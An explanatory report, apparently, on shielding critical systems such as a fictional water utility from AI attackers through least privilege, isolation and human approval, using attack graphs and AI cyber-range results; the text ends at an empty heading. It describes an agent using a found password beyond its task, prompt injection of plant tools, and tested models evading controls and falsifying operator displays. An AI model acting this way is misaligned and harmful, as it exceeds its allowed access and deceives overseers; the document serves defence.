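# Least privilege, isolation and human authorisation as safeguards for critical systems against capable AI attackers

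## Critical systems and the AI attackers they face

Critical infrastructure is the equipment behind services that a society cannot go long without, such as drinking water, electricity and hospital care. Computers control much of this equipment, opening valves, starting pumps and tripping breakers, and many of them are now connected, directly or indirectly, to the internet. People have attacked such systems through these connections for years. Attackers can now also use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write attack software and analyse equipment manuals in minutes, and some AI systems carry out long series of actions on a network without a person directing each step.

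Defenders can use three older safeguards against AI attackers. Least privilege means giving each person, program or device only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Isolation means disconnecting a system from all other networks while keeping it running. Human authorisation means that a named person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Engineers designed these safeguards to stop human intruders, and how well they work against a capable AI is an open question.

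### A water utility as the running example

Alder Valley Water is a fictional utility that serves 60,000 people. Its layout loosely follows a general model in *Cybersecurity for the Water and Wastewater Sector* (Tang, Marron and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but adds chemical dosing. According to the guide, the United States has 4,005 community water systems in this size class, 447 larger ones, and about 40,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

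| Part | What it holds | What it connects to |
|---|---|---|
| Office network | Email, billing, maintenance records, staff laptops | The internet and the intermediate zone |
| Intermediate zone | A remote access server and a copy of plant data, between two firewalls | The office network, the internet and the control room |
| Control room | SCADA servers, operators' screens, one engineering workstation | The intermediate zone and the PLCs |
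| PLCs | Controllers at the treatment plant and nine pump stations | The control room (partly over a telephone company's network), sensors, pumps and valves |
| Pumps | Machines that move water from river to plant and from plant to homes | The PLCs |
| Chemical dosing | A chlorine tank, a dosing pump and an analyser that measures chlorine in the water | One PLC at the plant |
| Vendor's remote link | A login for technicians of the firm that supplied the dosing equipment | The remote access server, over the internet |

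A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or breakers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software lets operators monitor and control a plant. In normal operation, the analyser measures the chlorine, the PLC compares the reading with a target, and the dosing pump speeds up or slows down without anyone intervening. An operator can see the chlorine level on a SCADA screen and change the target. Once or twice a year, an engineer uses the workstation to load a new program into the PLC.

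A water utility can separately grant the powers to watch a control system, change its targets and replace its program. The separation matters most for the dosing system, because too little chlorine leaves germs alive in the water and far too much makes people ill.

The vendor's link exists because equipment fails at night and the people who understand it live elsewhere. A technician logs in to the remote access server, which opens a separate connection into the control room. Unless the utility restricts the session, the technician can then do whatever a person in the control room could do, as Tang and colleagues point out. Other links are easier to forget. In a guide to isolating vital systems, ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, tells operators to record connections to corporate systems, vendors, the internet, cloud services and neighbouring utilities. It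 also warns about shared services. If Alder Valley's control room checks passwords against the office network's user directory, an attacker who takes over that directory can give himself an operator's access.

### How operational technology differs from office computing

Everything in the table from the control room down is operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The office network is information technology (IT). OT was once isolated from IT and ran on specialised hardware with proprietary protocols. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), operators later adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols so that they could connect plants to business systems and access them remotely. This made the plants cheaper to run but much less isolated.

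Office systems and OT also have different priorities. An office that suspects an intruder can shut down the affected servers and apologise to its customers, but if Alder Valley stops its pumps, pressure falls and the hospital, the fire crews and everyone else lose water. NIST therefore ranks the integrity and availability of OT ahead of confidentiality, and puts safety above all three. It asks operators to plan for incidents including altered commands and alarm thresholds, interference with safety systems, and false information on operators' screens, which can hide a change or trick a conscientious operator into making a harmful one.

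OT equipment also stays in service longer than office machines and is patched less often. The teaching text *Securing Specialized, OT, and Legacy Systems* gives it a life of 15 to 30 years, against three to five for office machines, and an annual maintenance window for patches, where offices install them monthly or on demand. The figures are rough, but plants have good reason to patch less often, since a patch may require a restart, which may stop the process. NIST also wants operators to test patches under field conditions before installing them. Louis Eichenbaum of the security vendor ColorTokens, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security*, says many industrial devices cannot be patched quickly without disruption. A publicly known flaw that an office fixes within a month can therefore stay open in a plant for a year or longer.

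The most important difference for an attacker is that many controllers accept commands without checking who sent them. Modbus and DNP3, two common industrial protocols, frequently lack any authentication, according to the same teaching text. A PLC without authentication will execute a well-formed command from any machine that can reach it. Being able to send it a message is therefore almost the same as being able to control it, and the checking has to happen in the surrounding network. When Tang and colleagues captured Modbus messages in a laboratory, anyone on the line could read the commands and data until the team put encryption devices at both ends.

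Governments want operators to add the missing checks. Zero trust systems check identity and permission at every request and grant nothing for being inside the network. The draft revision of NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) adds advice on applying zero trust to OT. The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued its own guidance in October 2026 but acknowledged that old equipment may not support the controls usual in offices, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

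Actual practice lags behind this. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the equipment involved should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and was not separated from the rest of the network. Alder Valley, with its two firewalls, is better defended than many real utilities.

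### Three kinds of AI attacker

"AI attacker" covers a person using an AI, an agent acting outside its instructions, and an operator-installed tool that misbehaves or that someone manipulates. These attackers start with different network positions, credentials (anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate) and knowledge of the plant.

**A person using an AI** usually starts outside, with no credentials and often with no idea how a waterworks operates, but the AI makes up for that ignorance. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, describes one such case. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, with Anthropic's model Claude doing most of the technical work. The intruder had shown no interest in OT. While exploring the network, Claude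 found a server that linked plant data to the office, identified it as a way towards the controls, read the vendor's documentation and ran an automated attempt to guess the password. The guesses failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder got into the OT network.

Dragos judged that the AI contributed speed and familiarity with known techniques, but nothing new against industrial equipment. Even so, that speed and familiarity remove a protection many plants used to have, which was that their systems were so unusual that nobody bothered to study them. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), the security consultant Victor Wieczorek puts the cost of a one-off attack on an obscure system at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind Claude). His figure is rhetorical rather than measured, but it is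 hard to dispute that such attacks are getting cheaper and faster.

**An agent acting outside its instructions** can be an attacker even when nobody intends harm. An agent is an AI system that acts by itself to complete a task, and it becomes an attacker when it uses means that its user never allowed. Suppose that Alder Valley gives an agent the job of reconciling pump maintenance records, and the agent's login to one database has expired. The agent finds a password that an engineer saved in a shared folder, tries it, and gets into the remote access server. It started on the office network with valid credentials and permission to read internal documents, which the Monterrey intruder had to fight to get. Its activity also looks legitimate because most of it is the work it was assigned.

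**An installed tool** can start even closer to the equipment. Alder Valley might buy software that uses vibration and flow readings to predict which pump will fail next. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, describes how such tools go wrong. An outsider may manipulate one by prompt injection, which means planting text in the material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Even without an outsider, a model can drift, losing accuracy as the plant changes after training, and a language model can produce a plausible but false reading.

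The harm depends on what the tool is allowed to do. An operator can still catch a bad recommendation, but if the tool sets the chlorine target itself, the error goes straight to the dosing pump. CISA warns that problems with such active systems can escalate before operators notice. It says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant, and it prefers designs in which the plant sends data to the tool without giving the tool persistent inbound access. Operators may not always know they have this choice to make, because some OT devices now come with AI built in, and the AI may need an internet connection to work.

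These cases can overlap. A person with their own AI might plant text in a maintenance log that Alder Valley's tool will read, and so use the tool's access without logging in to anything.

### What intelligence can and cannot do without a path

All of these attackers can act on equipment only through some path. A more intelligent attacker chooses better among the existing paths and may find some that the defender missed. To overdose Alder Valley's water from outside, an attacker needs a foothold in the office or the vendor's password, then a way through the intermediate zone, then a machine that can reach the dosing PLC, then a command that the PLC accepts and the pump can physically carry out. This chain is called an attack path, and the odds of completing it depend on every link. Tang and colleagues mention that some water systems in the United States have no SCADA and work entirely by hand.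 No AI, however intelligent, can send a command to the pumps in those systems.

People count as links too, because an attacker can reach a system through them without crossing a firewall. The attacker might telephone the night operator, pose as the vendor and talk her into raising the chlorine target, or might infect a memory stick that a contractor carries into the control room.

Put this way, the claim is close to a truism, and it offers less comfort than it might seem to, partly because defenders seldom have a full list of their own paths. A US Government Accountability Office review of September 2026, which Infosecurity Magazine reported, found that only seven of 22 civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to inventory their networked OT and similar devices, two years after the deadline. An undiscovered flaw in a firewall is also a path, and no diagram shows it. AI is good at searching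 for such things quickly and persistently, and in Monterrey it picked out the server that mattered within hours.

Some paths to the equipment also have to remain. Engineers occasionally need to reprogram the dosing PLC, and an attacker who takes over the engineering workstation can use the same path. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion article, points out that a firewall that allows an authorised connection has not established whether the change sent over it is legitimate. The defender therefore has to decide who may make a particular change to a particular device at a particular time. The claim also applies only to equipment, since attackers can steal the billing database without reaching a pump.

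Defenders can put safeguards on the AI model or on the systems it might attack. Model-side safeguards are controls on the AI itself, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who may use it. The company that develops or hosts the model mostly decides on these, and Alder Valley has little say in them unless it bought the model. System-side safeguards are controls on the networks, permissions, people and equipment that an AI would have to get through, and the utility largely has to build and pay for these itself. The main reason to want both kinds is that one can hold when the other fails. In Monterrey, the intruder got extensive help from commercial models, but the attempt on the industrial gateway failed at a login page protected by a single password.

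## How an attack depends on an unbroken path

Security researchers map the paths an attacker could take with an attack graph, a diagram of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, traces the term to Swiler and Phillips, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. In their 1998 paper, *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, each node represents a state of access, meaning which machines the attacker has reached, with what powers, and what the attacker has changed there so far. Each edge is a single action that leads from one state to the next, taken either by the attacker or by an "unwitting assistant", such as a clerk who opens an infected attachment.

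Jha, Sheyner and Wing later defined attack graphs formally in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Their graph is G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ, L), where S is the set of states, τ the possible moves between them, S₀ the states in which an attacker can start, Sₛ the states in which the attacker has succeeded, and L the facts that hold in each state. An attack is any sequence of moves from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ.

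A cut set is a set of edges whose removal leaves no such sequence. The same idea works with nodes, as in an example from *Fast-MCS* (2026), which describes a tool for finding cut sets. In a German communications network, the loss of Frankfurt, Leipzig and Hannover disconnects Ulm from Hamburg, but so does the loss of Frankfurt and Leipzig alone. Those two cities are a minimal cut set, meaning that nobody can drop one of them and still have a cut. (Reliability engineers use the phrase differently. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), a minimal cut set is a smallest combination of compromised components that lets the attack succeed.)

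### The graph of Alder Valley

A first version of Alder Valley's graph is small enough to write out. The harm is a dangerous overdose of chlorine, and the attacker starts on the internet.

| The attacker has | Step | The attacker then has |
|---|---|---|
| A computer on the internet | A clerk opens an infected attachment | An office laptop |
| A computer on the internet | The attacker logs in with the vendor's stolen password | A session on the remote access server |
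| An office laptop | The attacker finds and uses an engineer's saved password | A session on the remote access server |
| A session on the remote access server | The server opens a connection to the control room | An operator's powers |
| An operator's powers | The dosing PLC accepts a much higher chlorine target | A dosing pump at full speed |
| A dosing pump at full speed | The pump delivers more chlorine than is safe | Overdosed water |

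The route through the office takes five steps and the route through the vendor's login takes four. Both share the last three steps, which start at the remote access server, so removing any one of those three leaves no path. The smallest cut is therefore a single edge. The utility could instead block both ways onto the server, the vendor's login and the saved password. Those two edges form a minimal cut set, because blocking only one would leave a route open, but this option takes two changes instead of one.

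Some of the three single edges are easier to give up than others. Operators need to send commands to the PLC unless they run the dosing by hand. The utility could close the connection from the remote access server, but the vendor's technicians would then have to drive to the plant. Or it could fit a dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose even at full speed.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses this choice as a game between an attacker and a defender, and proves that the defender does best by guarding a smallest cut between the attacker's start and the target. If the guarded points do not form a cut, the attacker can take a path that avoids them all. On any single path, the best place to cut is the point nearest the target, which at Alder Valley favours the pump.

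The calculation gets harder on a larger network. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of individual edges to remove, but defenders rarely remove edges one at a time. A software patch, for instance, removes every edge that relied on one flaw. Jha and colleagues showed that finding the fewest types of attack step to eliminate is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as networks grow. They offer an approximate method with a proven limit on how far its answer can be from the minimum.

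### The odds along a chain

Probabilities can be added to the graph to compare attackers. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not describe any real plant.

If each step of the five-step route through the office succeeds half the time, and the steps are independent, the whole route succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, the probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The attacker's chance of success at each step has less than doubled, but the chance of completing the route is 19 times higher. A long chain therefore gives good protection against a mediocre attacker but much less against a good one.

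Retries matter at least as much as skill. A step that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 300 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. A program can easily make 300 tries, which would be tedious for a person. Retries help even more if the attacker can keep each position while working on the next step. If each of the five steps works half the time and the attacker gets ten tries at each, the route succeeds 99.5% of the time.

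This calculation assumes that each try is independent of the others, and often it isn't. A list of likely passwords that lacks the right one will fail on every run. Suppose the 1% means that one plant in a hundred has a particular flaw. Three hundred tries against a plant without the flaw achieve nothing, but one try against each of 300 plants has a 95% chance of finding at least one that has it. When attempts take little effort, the attackers who benefit most are therefore those who don't care which town they harm, and the United States has tens of thousands of small water systems they could try.

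The steps may also not be independent, which usually helps the attacker. Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013), in *k-Zero Day Safety*, give an example with an outer and an inner machine behind a firewall. The firewall blocks direct connections to the inner machine, so an outsider has to take over the outer one first. But both run the same remote login program, so one unknown flaw in it is enough to get through both steps. If two of Alder Valley's five steps depended on the same flaw, the attacker's chance of completing all five, at 0.5 per step, would double to 6.3%.

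A bypass helps an attacker more than a shared flaw does. Suppose that one administrator account works everywhere at Alder Valley, and that an attacker has a 0.2 chance of stealing it and using it to cause the harm directly. The attack now fails only if both the bypass and the chain fail, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.969. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 3.1% to 22.5%. Even if the utility spent its whole budget on the five-step chain and made it impossible to complete, the attacker would still have a 20% chance of success.

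### Making a step harder and removing it

Suppose Alder Valley faces the attacker who succeeds nine times in ten at each step, and adds a control that cuts the chance of success at one of the five steps from 0.9 to 0.1. The attacker's chance of completing the whole route falls from 59% to 6.6%. But if the attacker can make 50 independent tries at the hardened step, that chance rises to 65%. This is higher than before the utility added the control, because at least one success in 50 tries at 0.1 is more likely than success in a single try at 0.9.

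If the utility removes the step, the probability of completing the whole route is zero, however good the attacker is at the other four steps and even if it tries three hundred times. This is the main reason to prefer removing connections and permissions to guarding them. Removal stays effective as attackers get more skilled and attempts get cheaper, while controls that make a step harder lose value.

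It is hard to know when an edge is really missing. In Swiler and Phillips's method, an attacker profile lists the assumed attacker's tools and skill, and helps to set the probability on each edge. The profile can also determine whether an edge appears at all, since some steps require a certain tool. A step that looks impossible for a novice may therefore be possible for an expert, or for a novice with an AI. A missing edge is worth counting only if its absence depends on the plant and holds for every attacker.

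A firewall rule does not quite meet that standard. Wang and colleagues include connections that a firewall currently blocks in their graphs, because a flaw in the firewall could reopen them. They count how many different unknown flaws an attacker would need at the same time, without estimating how likely each flaw is, and call that number k. In their example, k is one while anyone may contact the login program on the outer machine, and rises to two once the administrator allows only listed addresses. They add that defenders need a larger k when more unknown flaws are in circulation. If AI makes such flaws easier to find, k = 2 may no longer be adequate for a network where it once was, even if the network itself has not changed.

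Most controls therefore only make a step harder, including many that people describe as blocking or separating. An edge is missing if no cable was installed, or if a dosing pump is too small to cause an overdose, because no software flaw can make the pump bigger.

*Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph* (Buczkowski et al., 2022) models the SCADA system of a real, medium-sized utility whose name and sector are confidential. In the model, the attacker's most likely path succeeded with probability 0.27 when there were no controls. A cheap package of controls cut this to 0.05, mostly by limiting what people could do remotely and which USB drives they could use. Using every available control at its highest level cut it to 0.005, at nearly eight times the direct cost of the cheap package.

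The figure never reached zero because even the top grade on the team's four-point scale for controls only cut a step's probability to a tenth. The team treated network segmentation the same way. The inputs were also rough. The team set the starting probabilities by counting recorded uses of each technique by hacking groups and dividing by ten, and the grades were analysts' opinions. The results are useful for comparing packages of controls, but 0.005 is not a measurement of that utility's risk, let alone its risk from an AI that can try many times.

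Making steps harder is still worth the money, because it stops weaker attackers, slows stronger ones and gives staff more time to notice an intrusion. But the defender has to harden the right steps. In a toy example from the same study, two controls would cut the attacker's chance of success at the steps they cover to 0.1 and 0.2, yet the attacker still succeeds with certainty by a route that avoids both.

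### Edges missing from the map

The six edges in Alder Valley's table describe the network an engineer would draw from memory. They leave out the contractor's memory stick, the telephone call to the night operator and the user directory the control room may share with the office. They also leave out the supplier of the SCADA software, who could ship a tampered update.

With these edges added, closing the connection from the remote access server no longer cuts the graph, because every new route bypasses it. Of the three single-edge cuts, only the one at the pump still works, since every route to an overdose still ends there.

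The utility that Buczkowski and colleagues studied had most of these routes. Its network was nominally divided into zones, but office administrators could grant rights in the control system from their desks, and staff uploaded data files from the office that in effect controlled the plant. An internet-facing page allowed control from outside. Staff carried data on USB drives to machines with no internet connection, the kind of route the Stuxnet virus used to spread. Radio links to the remote sites were unencrypted.

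Some edges appear because of how people work. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, an essay on network defence, gives the example of an administrator, Bob, who manages a critical server from his own workstation. Anyone with administrator rights on Bob's workstation can take over the server through him, and so can anyone who compromises one of those people. An inventory lists the server and the workstation as separate items and does not show that the server's security depends on the workstation's. A person who uses the same password on two unconnected networks also creates an edge, which network diagrams do not show.

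Even an accurate map of attack paths goes out of date. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used system for managing accounts and permissions. The graph of an Active Directory network can have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges, and it changes whenever an administrator grants a permission or signs in somewhere new. According to Ngo, most earlier methods calculate the best cut for a single snapshot, and that cut becomes less effective as the network changes. Ngo also cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most powerful accounts, although the recommended design allows none.

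Some permissions have to stay because the work depends on them, such as those that let engineers reprogram the dosing PLC. Ngo notes that an administrator therefore has to review each proposed removal, and that sometimes not every path can be cut. In that case, he recommends placing decoys along the remaining paths, so that an intruder who follows one sets off an alarm.

Industrial plants are also hard to map, because the usual scanning tools can disturb the equipment. Buczkowski and colleagues recount a routine scan that made a robotic arm swing 180 degrees, and a security test at a gas company that strayed into the SCADA network and cut the gas supply for four hours. For their own study, they relied on a system diagram and suspected attack paths from industrial engineers, which was safer but limited the result to what the engineers knew.

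AI tools add links to the path an attacker can follow. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes staff at critical facilities using public chatbots to troubleshoot or write code without telling anyone. It also gives a hypothetical case in which a grid operator's AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because someone has tampered with a document it reads. If many utilities buy the same assistant, the same tampered document could reach all of them.

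### The objection that some path always exists

Many people who worry about very capable AI would say this effort is pointless, because a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way through whatever the defenders build. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) attributes roughly this view to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligence could outsmart any containment, so the controls have to come before it exists.

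Experience gives the objection some support. Ngo cites another survey, in which hired human testers took complete control of up to 82% of the networks they assessed. Defenders have often been wrong about their own networks, and an AI attacker that reads faster and tries more often than a human would probably surprise them at least as often.

However, an attacker's intelligence does not by itself add a connection to the plant. To say that the AI will find a path is to say that the defender's map omits one that already exists or that the AI can get somebody to build. Jha and colleagues prove that their graphs include every attack that is possible in the analyst's model of the network. If that model leaves out a contractor's memory stick, the graph can miss attacks that use it, even though the proof is valid.

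A cut divides the graph in two, with the attacker on one side and the harm on the other. The defender needs a complete list only of the edges that cross the divide. Everything on the attacker's side can stay unmapped, because the defender can assume that the AI already controls all of it. The defence therefore doesn't depend on proving that a map of the whole utility is complete, which nobody can do.

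The length of that list depends on where the utility draws the boundary. A list for Alder Valley's control room would include cables, wireless links, memory sticks, software updates, telephone calls and everyone with a key, and no sensible engineer would be certain that it was complete. A list for the dosing pump might contain only a power lead, a signal cable, the pipework, a hand switch and the few people who can enter the room. An engineer can walk round the pump and check each one. The Microsoft essay describes a related advantage for defenders, who can have full information about their own network while an attacker has to learn it piece by piece.

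Dubber and Lazar describe a harder case, in which an AI agent has spread copies of itself across the internet, so cutting one link or seizing one machine would not stop it. This is a strong argument against trying to contain such an agent at its source. In the graph, though, the copies only add starting points, and a cut close to the target works however many there are. Dubber and Lazar themselves recommend dividing infrastructure networks into separate segments and keeping manual controls that work when the digital ones fail.

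Someone who thinks a path always exists should be able to name an edge that crosses the line the defender has drawn, or show that testers regularly get across lines that defenders had checked and believed closed. The 82% figure is not evidence of either kind, because it covers ordinary office networks, most of which had probably never been cut. A defender who says no path exists has to list the crossings, let hostile experts try to add to the list, and check it again after every repair or upgrade. The defender also has to show that the plant can still operate without the missing edge.

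The objection is hardest to answer for that last requirement. A small pump rules out an overdose, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from stopping the pump and letting untreated water through. That harm has its own graph, whose last edge cannot simply be removed because staff need to be able to switch off a chlorine pump quickly.

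## What AI attackers have achieved in tests

The odds in Alder Valley's attack graph were only illustrative. Several organisations have had AI models attack practice networks, and the results give a rough idea of which steps a capable model can complete, how long it takes and what it costs. Most of these tests used a cyber range, a simulated network for trying out attacks and defences. Headlines usually omit where the attacker started and which defences it faced, but a result is hard to interpret without knowing both.

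### AISI's first two ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

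Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas an intrusion combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. It has four subnets and about 20 machines, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and the designers arranged a chain of weaknesses from that starting point to the goal. The network has no defenders and lacks the usual defensive software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms elsewhere.

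Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text used to measure a model's work. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, so AISI expects it would have got further with a higher one.

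AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed the whole simulation by July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

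AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial system. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, but it got stuck in the office-style IT systems in front of the industrial equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack that equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The IT systems had therefore delayed the best available model by about a month.

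Retrying can make up for much of the unreliability of a three-in-ten success rate. Five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. AISI's first two ranges had nobody to alert, but on a real network a failed attempt might alert someone and spoil the next one.

### Zero Energy, a hardened network

A model that finishes The Last Ones has followed a route deliberately built into the range. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no such route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

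The range represents the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate Active Directory installations, for the company's general business, its administrators and its research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software on the computers automatically looks for malicious activity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

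The models started on a machine with standard security testing tools and a network connection, but no login. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the top administrator's password for the research network. This would give them control of the network's Windows systems.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
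| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. The five hours given in several headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

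The models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This behaviour resembles part of OpenAI's definition of "Critical" cyber capability, under which a model can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI already places both Astra models at that level.

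The test differed from an attack on a real company in many ways, and the differences do not all favour the same side.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Easier than using the public versions, which have safeguards against such attacks |
| No security team and no AI system responded to alarms | Easier for the attacker |
| Credential Guard, a Windows feature that shields stored login secrets, was off because it worked poorly in the simulation | Easier |
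| The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards | Easier than a fully updated network |
| A router error let the models reach internal servers from the start | Easier |
| The goal was narrow: one administrator's password hash | Easier than a full theft or shutdown |
| The network was small and used no cloud services | Unclear |
| There were no real users to trick and no forgotten old systems | Harder |
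| The internet was off, and no person guided the models | Harder |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of the models' performance, since better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human helper could all improve it. But the results don't establish a minimum chance of breaking into a well-run company, because much of what the table lists made the test network easier to attack than such a company's network would be.

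Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The second point is probably more relevant to a small utility with default passwords.

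### A route the designers missed

The designers of Zero Energy intended the models to break into the outward-facing machines first and work inwards. The router error let a model make its connections look internal and reach the protected servers directly, though still without a password. AISI compared this to starting from "assumed compromise", as if an earlier intruder had already got inside.

The error made the test easier, but it also shows that experts can overlook such faults. SpecterOps had helped to build the network, NCSC had reviewed the architecture, and AISI's own checks missed the fault. An attack graph based on the experts' understanding of the network would have lacked an edge that existed. Alder Valley's engineers are unlikely to be better at finding such faults in their own firewalls.

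This case is stronger evidence for the view that some path always exists than the surveys of ordinary office networks, because experts had examined the network and believed it closed, yet two models reached the goal every time. However, all 23 successful runs took place on the same network with the same router error, so they are good evidence that the models are consistent but much weaker evidence about other networks. The designers were also defending a whole company network, which has far more possible crossings than the few around a dosing pump.

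AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside. That should show how much of the result depended on the error.

### Booz Allen's industrial laboratory

Zero Energy contains no valves or motors, but Booz Allen, a US consultancy that sells cyber security services, has tested models against industrial equipment in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The results came out in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a stand-in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive, sensors and a robotic arm. Booz Allen divided the network into layered zones, as in a working factory, and isolated the laboratory from the outside world.

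The operators told the models where the subnet boundaries were, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses and moved into the systems that ran production. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

One model took just over 16 minutes to get from the network's outer edge into the control zone and start acting there. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, gives the same figure. This time should not be read as an average. The figure of eight out of eight counts objectives rather than attempts, so it is not a success rate.

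The models mostly used techniques that would have been familiar to a skilled engineer, relying mainly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords. They saved time because a single run combined research, attack development and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists and days of work. The models also detected details that a tired person might miss. One picked out a protective relay, a device that trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, from its unusual network traffic. It identified the relay as safety-critical and worked out a way an attacker might interfere with it.

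The most worrying finding for a plant like Alder Valley is that one gateway held live, logged-in sessions with fourteen devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The gateway relays traffic between the SCADA software and the equipment, and anyone who controlled it could command all fourteen devices without another password. The model also recognised that it could send real commands while making "the operator screens lie".

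Alder Valley's SCADA servers have to communicate with the PLCs at the treatment plant and nine pump stations. If the servers hold standing connections to all of them, the attack graph has one edge into the SCADA system and a separate edge from there to each site. An attacker who gets into the SCADA system then has a path to all ten sites, so they are not ten independent obstacles.

Firewalls, segmentation and security software on the machines slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The models often responded by changing method or finding another route. In another test, a model edited the wrong copy of an operator's display, saw that nothing had changed in the control room, and kept searching until it found the right one.

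Booz Allen also required the models to pause for human approval before any physical action. This rule kept people and equipment safe during the experiment, but a real attacker would leave it out, so the test doesn't measure human authorisation as a defence. To measure that, the equipment would have to block the command until a person approved it, and the model would have to try to bypass the block or deceive that person.

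### Frenos's planning study

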